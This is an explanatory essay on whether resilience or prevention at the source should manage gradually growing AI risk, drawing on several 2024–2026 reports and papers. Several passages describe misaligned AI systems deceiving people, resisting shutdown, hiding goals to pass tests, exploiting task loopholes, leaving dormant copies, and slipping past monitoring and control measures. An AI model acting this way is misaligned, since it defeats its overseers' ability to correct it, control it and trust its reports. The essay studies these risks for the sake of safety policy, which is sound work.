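# Resilience or prevention: how to manage AI risk that grows gradually

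## Gradual AI risk and the two ways of managing it

Gradual AI risk is danger from artificial intelligence (AI) that builds up in many steps over years, without a sudden jump in what the technology can do. Researchers disagree about how to manage it. Some think society can rely on resilience, as it did with earlier technologies, by strengthening defences where harm occurs and adapting as problems appear. Others argue that AI systems whose goals differ from ours require prevention at the source, even if the danger grows slowly. On this view, developers must get a system's goals right before anyone depends on it, or not build it.

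### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system pursues ends that its developer or user did not intend, with no ill-intentioned person directing it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give an example in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. A person tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. It carried out the instruction as worded, but the wording left out things the person took for granted. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from accidents because a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, even though the design or command did not match what people wanted.

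The mismatch can arise in training as well as in instructions. Developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, describes two ways in which training goes wrong. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin lay in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This second kind of fault is harder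 to catch by testing, because in the original levels an agent that had learned to go to the coin would have behaved the same as one that had learned to go to that spot.

The fault is harmless in a game. But a far more capable system with a wrong goal might give false information, hide what it has done or resist shutdown, since each of these would help it keep pursuing that goal. Experts differ widely on how likely this is to lead to a lasting loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider such outcomes implausible, while others think human extinction is possible.

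Misuse differs from misalignment because a person directs the harm, as when a criminal uses AI to write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password. There is someone to deter, catch or keep away from the tool. With misalignment there is no such person, and the user may be entirely honest. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. That is still misuse, because a person chose it, even if the damage resembles what a misaligned system would do unprompted.

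### Why slow growth seems to favour adaptation

Many warnings about AI describe a sudden event, in which a system improves quickly, escapes control and does irreversible damage before anyone can react. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive path. On the alternative, accumulative path, many smaller disruptions interact and amplify one another until a triggering event causes a weakened society to collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on existential risk from incremental AI development, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had already observed in 2002 that even a very slow catastrophe matters for present policy, because early choices may decide whether society ends up heading towards it.

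A risk can grow gradually without being caused by misalignment, and the reverse is also true. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario depends largely on people such as cyberattackers, so much of it is misuse. Bengio and colleagues also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, without any system evading oversight. The two camps disagree most about risks that are both gradual and caused by misalignment, where many organisations come to rely step by step on systems with unintended goals and no single step looks alarming.

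A danger that grows slowly can give people time to notice the first harms, work out the cause, and change a product, a rule or a habit before worse harms arrive. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies disasters by how they reach global scale. Some, such as an asteroid strike, are large from the outset. Others grow through one huge step, as when a few people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. An epidemic cascades, meaning it grows through many moderate steps, and cascading risks typically give people more opportunities to respond. When a harm grows exponentially, an early response can be worth far more than a late one. If a harm starts with a single case and doubles every month, there are 8 cases after three months and 1,024 after ten, so an intervention at ten months faces 128 times as many cases as one at three months.

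Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include an abrupt AI catastrophe among their worked examples. In their scenario, unforeseen rapid learning produces an agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class it as a one-step disaster. If the same danger built up over years, it would count as a cascading disaster, and the prospects for response would improve.

That improvement depends on conditions, and the same authors list ways in which a cascading risk can still get past the response. It may make cooperation harder, outrun the institutions that should stop it, or go unrecognised as a risk for a long time. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it caused disease, and people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Both hazards grew very gradually. What counts as fast also depends on who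 has to respond. Five years is a long time for a software company but may be a short time for a legislature or a treaty negotiation.

### Resilience, and three measures that share the name prevention

Resilience is the capacity to limit, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, whatever its origin. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its parts with AI-enabled cyberattacks. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, resists these attacks. Organisations absorb them by isolating infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations running. Offline copies of the data allow recovery without paying a ransom, and incident reports help others adapt. These measures are all downstream defences, which protect the place where harm would occur rather than changing the AI model, and would also work against a human intruder.

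Some resilience measures sound like prevention because they lower the chance that an attack succeeds. But a measure like a password check makes the target harder to hurt and leaves the attacker's tool as dangerous as before, whereas prevention at the source changes the tool or keeps it from existing.

Recovery after a shock and long-run adjustment are also distinct abilities. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to measure how ready a country is for advanced AI, calls the first coping capacity and the second adaptive capacity, and acknowledges a tension between them. Adapting may mean giving up the system that coping restores. Adaptive capacity ought to matter more for a danger that grows over years. A hospital that restores its records after every attack is coping well, but if the attacks get steadily worse, it will eventually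 need a different way of keeping records.

Prevention at the source means stopping a hazard from arising. In debates about AI the word "prevention" covers three measures that work quite differently.

Alignment means giving a system goals that match the intentions of its developers and users, and checking that they match before anyone relies on the system. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an open scientific problem with some promising lines of research, such as examining a model's internal components for signs of trouble. Companies also use the word for training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which is mainly a defence against misuse, and people often confuse the two meanings.

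Delaying a system, or not building it, doesn't require solving the alignment problem, but everyone able to build it has to hold back. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat delaying or forgoing a system as an ordinary option in accident prevention, and note that people may sometimes want to give up an accident-prone technology in favour of safer alternatives.

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain a powerful capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models and nobody can recall them.

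Nonproliferation suits misuse much better than misalignment. If a government licenses only three companies to build the most powerful systems, the licences keep those systems away from criminals but do not correct any unintended goals the systems have acquired. A system perfectly aligned with its user, however, will serve a malicious user faithfully. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. This counts against licences and export controls but not against alignment, which they address with separate arguments. The distinction is not absolute, since a regulator that refuses every licence in effect imposes a delay.

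A society can pursue resilience and prevention together. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's July 2026 research agenda, has separate chapters on developing trustworthy systems, control and societal resilience. But some measures that help one approach can hinder the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models because it spreads defensive tools and prevents concentration of power, but they concede that it might make a superintelligent AI, if one came to exist, harder to control.

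### The chance of a loss and the size of it

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a simple way to compare the approaches. For a risk to end in human extinction it has to get past three barriers. It must start, which happens with probability *c*. Given that it has started, it must spread to global scale, with probability *g*. Given that it has spread, it must be something humanity cannot survive, with probability *e*. The overall probability is the product:

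*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose a hazard has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the catastrophe has a 20% chance of becoming global, and a global catastrophe has a 10% chance of leaving no survivors. The chance of human extinction is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Halving any one of these three probabilities halves the chance of extinction to 0.5%.

Equal cuts in percentage points do not have equal effects. Cutting the chance of starting by ten points lowers the overall risk from 1% to 0.8% (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1), while cutting the chance of spreading by ten points lowers it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with the resources they have. A large budget should usually be split across all three factors, because each becomes harder to halve after the easy gains. Large asteroids are an exception. If one hits the Earth, the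 chance that the damage becomes global is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

Prevention at the source aims to lower *c*, and resilience in the broad sense aims to lower *g* and *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" only for lowering *e* and call lowering *g* "response". People who trust adaptation expect *g* to be small when a danger grows slowly, while those who want alignment first fear that a misaligned system could become like the asteroid, with *g* and *e* both staying near 100%, if it learned to defeat the response.

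The formula does not model interactions between the barriers, as the paper acknowledges, and an open model release could plausibly raise *c* and lower *g* at once. It also describes a single risk, whereas a gradual danger may subject the same defences to repeated shocks. The same reasoning applies beyond extinction to any unrecoverable loss, meaning one after which no further correction is possible, such as a permanent loss of human control.

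Economists have used a two-part version of this distinction since Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, separated lowering the probability of a loss (self-protection) from lowering its size (self-insurance). Replacing old wiring makes a house fire less likely, while installing sprinklers makes it less destructive. If the yearly chance of a fire is 2% and the damage would be $300,000, the expected loss is $6,000 a year, and halving either number reduces it to $3,000. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the distinction to countries pursuing their security, including when they can't buy insurance on a market.

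Halving the probability of a loss and halving its size reduce the expected loss equally, so on paper prevention and resilience are interchangeable. This no longer holds when the loss is unrecoverable. The owner of a house can rebuild after a fire, whether or not the damage was halved. But a measure that turns an unrecoverable catastrophe into one a society can recover from does more than reduce the damage, because it preserves the chance to learn and try again. Where no measure can limit the loss that much, the only option left is to reduce its probability. Much of the dispute over gradual AI risk is about whether the harm from a misaligned system could be kept recoverable.

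Experience with AI cannot yet settle whether resilience or prevention is the better way to manage gradual risk. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI harms, and no one has shown that alignment will hold for much more capable systems. They call this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Older hazards, such as software flaws, cars, social media, bank failures and ozone depletion, have a longer record. They all developed over years, and societies handled them with very different mixtures of adaptation and prevention and very different success. Which of these regimes succeeded through resilience, what made that possible, and is gradual AI risk similar enough for the same approach to work?

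## The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people and organisations learn to use it. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025, AI use also looked shallower than the headlines suggested. A study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Bengio and colleagues, who stress the number of users instead, report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use the leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the comparison with computers, because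 a computer cost far more than a chatbot and most people used chatbots infrequently.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can stay in control of very capable AI. In their account, people lose control in two steps. An AI system becomes more capable, and then it gains power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. Researchers who fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, mostly doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect alignment to be unreliable, but they think organisations can keep a system from gaining power by limiting its access, monitoring it and stopping it when it misbehaves.

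### Defences where the harm occurs

Advocates of resilience start with misuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model does not have. Suppose a criminal trying to break into a company sets up a program that uses AI to search social media for personal details about the staff, pick out likely targets, and write each of them a friendly email. He then logs in with the passwords he collects. A marketing firm could ask for the same email. Only the criminal's program shows what the email is for, and the model has no access to it. Training the model to refuse more requests would turn away honest users, and the criminal could still split the job into harmless-looking pieces.

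A developer could give the model more context, such as search history, to help it judge a user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. A model with access to users' personal data would also give thieves a new way to steal that data.

Advocates of resilience don't oppose training models to refuse harmful requests, which reduces harmful output and deters casual offenders. But they want the main protection to be downstream of the model. For phishing, this means email filters, browser protections against malicious websites, and staff training. For biological weapons, it means screening when someone tries to obtain the materials. Defenders spent decades building many of these protections against human attackers.

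Defenders can use AI as well. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training models to refuse such work would handicap defenders, and that determined attackers would train their own models. They would therefore judge a capability by whether it helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence-defence balance. They expect automated bug-finding to favour defenders in cybersecurity, whereas Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

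A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case based on the falling cost of training models. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise more developers, some of whom will release models without safeguards.

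Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Controls on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the rest. For example, a company worried about phishing can avoid some attacks by keeping its staff's contact details private, defend against others by limiting who may open sensitive files, and reduce the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also adapt to the warming that happens anyway, and where adaptation receives an estimated 27% of the money. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, while Narayanan and Kapoor make it the main defence.

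### What a resilience policy contains

Narayanan and Kapoor take their policy framework from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four approaches to governing a new technology. Under risk analysis, a regulator estimates the likely harms before release and sets rules based on that estimate. Under precaution, the regulator holds the technology back while serious doubts about its safety remain. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Resilience means accepting that some harms will happen and preparing society to absorb them without losing its core values and functions.

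Marchant and Stevens thought risk analysis and precaution suited AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish before people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Liability does better, but the cause of a harm is often uncertain, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Marchant and Stevens classed resilience with liability as a response that works after harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the work of resilience happens beforehand. For example, a hospital has to make its backups before an attack.

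Narayanan and Kapoor reject multiplying the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be and choosing the policy with the lowest total. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, the formula from the previous section still shows where a measure would act, but nobody could fill in the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions about AI turned out to be wrong.

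They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge that defence depends on, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, and more technical expertise in government;
- adding direct protections, such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
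- spreading AI and the authority over it, through competition, open model releases, and several regulators instead of one.

The authors call the institutional, knowledge-building and protective measures "no regret" policies, meant to help whatever AI becomes. They are more careful about spreading AI widely, which could backfire if a superintelligent system came to exist, so they recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

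Some of these measures would be easier to reverse than others. A government can merge its regulators again, but it cannot take back an open-weight model after release. The advice to proceed and stay ready to reverse is therefore poorly suited to open releases, at least for the most capable models.

### The objections to nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, partly because they think any limits on who can build powerful AI will become harder to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Regulators who license a handful of companies this year may have to monitor hundreds of small ones later, and criminals can ignore the licensing rules altogether.

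They also worry about what happens if the policy works. A few companies would hold most of the market, and only their employees would have the deep access that safety research needs. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw in it would expose all of them, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. The policy would also depend on a single barrier. If a model leaked or training suddenly became much cheaper, that barrier would fail everywhere at once, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences ready.

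Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is that a company that trusts no one else to make safety decisions may hand those decisions to its AI, along with more data and more authority to act. They think this would increase the power of AI systems, which the company wanted to avoid.

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI's effects on jobs had so far been ordinary, but he thought its dangers in hacking and biology justified "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling some models. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it rests on harms nobody has yet observed, restricts companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They noted that the US government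 once tried to restrict encryption software because it might help criminals. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent material. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag for open-weight models at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Defenders have to do their work within this lag, called the adaptation window, which runs from when a capability first appears to when it becomes widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor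 accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but argue that if it only gains a few months, governments should urgently use them to strengthen defences.

They also admit that governments have not done this. They call the federal record on resilience "underwhelming" and had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. Resilience needs lawmakers to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small public offices to improve their security.

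This is a serious problem for their argument, because they oppose nonproliferation largely because they think governments could not carry it out, and the same test should apply to resilience. Part of their answer is that resilience can fail in one place and hold in others. An underfunded hospital remains exposed while a bank with good security is protected, whereas a leaked model is available to everyone. They also think governments that neglect resilience now will take more drastic action later, with worse results.

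Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson is about misuse. They explain that their prediction about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their view of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, since a criminal does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They discuss systems that cause harm without a criminal in their 2025 essay, not in this reply.

### Whether the same defences stop misaligned AI

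In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that measures that protect against criminals, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, would also protect against a misaligned system. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They put it in the same class as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, no measurement made today could settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade.

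In this sense, "speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty and does not mean that the risk is small. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect. Astronomers knew which measurements would give them the answer, but AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a future, much more capable system would be misaligned.

The more substantial argument is about how organisations come to trust a system. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give it the chance, because a system has to prove reliable in less important work before it gets to make important decisions. One that took its instructions so literally would fail early, for example by stealing paperclips from a shop. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because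 safety concerns limited how fast each stage could expand.

A case in their own essay complicates this, because a system did well in testing, gained access to high-stakes work and then failed at it. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning. The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because researchers could count the missed cases and Epic overhauled the tool.

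A misaligned system might be harder to catch if it behaved well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI also improves the tools for detecting deception. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. This does not mean that the models are hiding dangerous goals.

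Defences against misuse also carry over only in part to misaligned AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe discouraging a harmful act by making it harder or by punishing it. Punishment can deter a criminal or a careless company, but a misaligned system has no ill-intentioned person behind it. Making the act harder works better, because a well-patched server is difficult for a person or a machine to break into, and a laboratory that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one whoever placed it.

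Most of these barriers are meant to keep outsiders out, but the AI system that worries people most may be an insider. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. Passwords keep strangers away from the account, but the agent has the password. Other measures protect the company here, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them too: narrow permissions, monitoring, actions that people can reverse, and automatic stops. If the agent can pay only up to $1,000 without a person's approval, the damage it can do is limited.

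But the company will want to raise the limit. After a year of correct small payments, it has good reason to allow $10,000, and later perhaps $1 million. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trust to grow this way, and usually that is sensible. However, if the agent's goals differ from the company's only in situations that small payments never produce, the payment record will not reveal the difference, just as the game agent in the previous section seemed to be seeking the coin until researchers moved it. The step from misuse to misalignment is therefore fairly strong for a system that attacks from outside, but weaker for one that people have gradually come to trust, which is the case that matters most for gradual AI risk.

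Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their analysis leaves out military AI. They also accept that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they give this as a reason to prevent such concentration of control.

### Living with a misaligned system

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that humanity could survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today stronger states contain it. Similarly, Barak expects the world to remain stable as long as far more computing power goes to systems that defend people than to systems that attack them.

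Barak expected rapid progress, with AI matching human abilities within two to four years, although he thought its economic effects would take longer. He also thinks that safety will not improve on its own. He notes that commercial aviation needed 50 years to cut its death rate about a hundredfold, and that there will be less time to make AI safe.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. One was that superintelligent systems might compress a century of invention into five years and produce several new ways to kill everyone, and defenders would have to stop all of them. A civilisation may not yet be capable of some defences, just as nobody could have deflected an asteroid in 1825. The other objection was that AI systems are much more alike than people are. If one copy of a model is misaligned, the other copies are too, and systems trained by similar methods may share the fault. Another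 reader, however, thought that different companies would at least produce systems with different values.

Barak answered that he was describing a world in which aligned systems dominate as completely as the United States dominates North Korea, not promising a good outcome. That condition is hard to meet because someone has to align most of the powerful systems first. Resilience then deals with the few that go wrong, but it cannot replace alignment for the rest.

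Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, asks what people should do once a system is outside human control. He separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. If the system is actively resisting, he proposes a planned escalation, from isolating individual machines to shutting down networks and, at worst, the power supply. People then have to eliminate the threat before restoring anything, because the system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. If people have lost control without any hostile system, for example because many automated systems interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

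Gruetzemacher argues that resilience makes both kinds of response possible. Some measures, such as manual shutdown controls for power plants that only people can operate, rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. These could make recovery possible, though very expensive, where it would otherwise have been impossible. Other measures, such as reserves of food and medicine, reduce the harm from a shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one. He considers these measures politically easier than pausing AI development.

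A plan to shut down AI systems fits sudden emergencies better than gradual ones. A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, but it is hard to say what should trigger a shutdown when a country relies on AI slightly more each year. Gruetzemacher does count this kind of dependence as a loss of control if people lose essential skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Growing dependence also makes a shutdown more expensive each year, so the reserves needed to get through one would have to grow too.

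### How much resilience exists

Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as one layer among several, so that if one safeguard fails, others remain. They describe current efforts as uneven and mostly untested. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* made resilience a research area of its own because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Neither goes as far as Narayanan and Kapoor in making downstream defence the main protection, although Kapoor helped write the Bengio report and Narayanan advised on it.

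One reason for the shortfall is a lack of funding. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so each company or agency has little incentive to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues list grants from Britain's AI Security Institute totalling up to £4 million, $10 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic effects, and $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy and related projects. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project has pledges of $500 billion over four years.

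It is also hard to tell how resilient a country is. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using indicators such as how quickly organisations install security patches, how many cybersecurity professionals a country has, and the size of its medical stockpiles. They tried this on Australia using public data and found several things to improve, including stockpiles for health emergencies and security practices across government. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what enough would be. Their trial also covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A country could score well on both and still have no way of noticing that its agencies relied on AI systems with the wrong goals.

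Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, apply the same approach to companies that deploy AI agents and try it out on Microsoft's public documents. In their account, a company makes society more vulnerable when its agents become part of critical infrastructure, and more resilient when it gives customers tools to monitor the agents and change how they work. They also warn that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Using the word that way can shift responsibility from the companies that release a technology to the people who have to adjust to it.

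## The case for prevention at the source

Some of the strongest criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that supports most of the same policies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group calls them "maybe 75% allies", because both sides want transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with superintelligent AI either wiping out humanity or leaving a few people permanently in power. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and then to become so capable that downstream defences no longer work.

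It compares the path to the face of Mount Everest rather than predicting a sudden jump. Every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, yet nobody would want to ski down it. Much of the argument depends on how capable AI eventually becomes, so it also applies to a danger that builds up over decades.

### A more capable attacker

Downstream defences such as email filters work well against criminals, but the AI Futures Project thinks they would fail against a far more capable attacker. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some care with emails will stop everyone else, but nothing an ordinary person does will stop the Mossad. The group thinks that relying on downstream defences against a superintelligence is like relying on a secure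 web connection against the Mossad. It would rather use alignment to make sure that a superintelligence doesn't want to harm us.

Ordinary computer security assumes that users can trust certain tools, such as spam filters, and that criminals will spend far less on any one victim than a government could. It also assumes that hackers cannot change the laws against hacking, even if they evade the police for years. A hostile superintelligence might break all of these assumptions. Spy agencies cannot rely on them either, so they work hard to find out whether their own staff are loyal. The CIA has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is.

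The comparison also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Because vetting sometimes fails, spy agencies limit what each officer can see, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would limit an AI agent's permissions. A hostile intelligence service is also dangerous largely because a state gives it money, staff and legal protection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system, however clever, is dangerous only if it gains that kind of power.

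They also doubt that AI can get far ahead of people at many important tasks. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why that limit should be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better. A reader of the project's reply objected that human records, in athletics for instance, tend to improve by smaller and smaller amounts. People's past progress means they had not reached the limit, but AI still might not go far beyond them. The project concedes that if AI stayed at a modest level, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might work indefinitely.

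Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give other reasons to doubt that society could adapt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may be able to attack systems before anyone has strengthened them. Like the readers who objected to Barak's essay, they think a superintelligence might create entirely new dangers. If ten dangerous technologies appear and defenders have an independent 95% chance of coping with each, the chance of coping with all ten is only about 60%.

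### Tests that a misaligned system could pass

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make a system prove itself in less important work before they trust it with more. The AI Futures Project replies that many people don't wait for proof. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In 2025 the social network X instructed its chatbot, Grok, to avoid political correctness, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". These cases show that AI can spread without any institution approving it. But a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still chooses the treatment, and everyone could see what was wrong with Grok.

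Even careful testing would not be enough if a system hid its aims. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes two ideas behind this worry. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a more capable system need not have better goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A system with an unintended goal could therefore gain from behaving well during tests if it worked out that its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off.

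Running more tests of the same kind can screen out careless AI systems but not those hiding a different goal. Suppose that of 100 systems, 80 are sound, 15 are careless and 5 are hiding a different goal. A careless system has a 10% chance of failing each test, while the other systems pass every test. After 50 tests, almost no careless systems remain, because each has only a 0.5% chance of passing them all. All 5 systems with hidden goals remain, and they make up 5.9% of the systems that passed, up from 5% at the start.

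A real system would probably not hide so well, because it would have to recognise every test, including those that look like ordinary work, and leave no trace in the reasoning that developers monitor. Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Their evidence shows that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but also that researchers can catch systems that misbehave. They also stress that nobody can yet give a model a particular goal by adjusting its parameters, or say with certainty why it made a choice. If researchers learned to do this, concealment would become much harder.

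### Institutions that lose their influence

Adaptation also needs institutions that can act, such as a legislature that can pass laws and a regulator that can enforce them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could slowly take this ability away, even if no system ever deceived anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people to function, so neglecting people harms the systems too. The paper suggests that this second reason may matter more, although people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it. The systems' dependence on people weakens as AI takes over human work.

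In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers as payment for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. If AI did the work more cheaply, workers would lose income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers need. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that did not. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the shift to AI. For a time most people might still become richer as the economy grew, but they would have less and less say in what it produced.

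Culture depends on people too. The harm an ideology can do has usually been limited, because a community it ruins can no longer spread it. But AI systems could produce and pass on ideas without people, and faster than people could learn which ones were harmful.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that would disappear if machines did their jobs.

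These systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can weaken another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also spend their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

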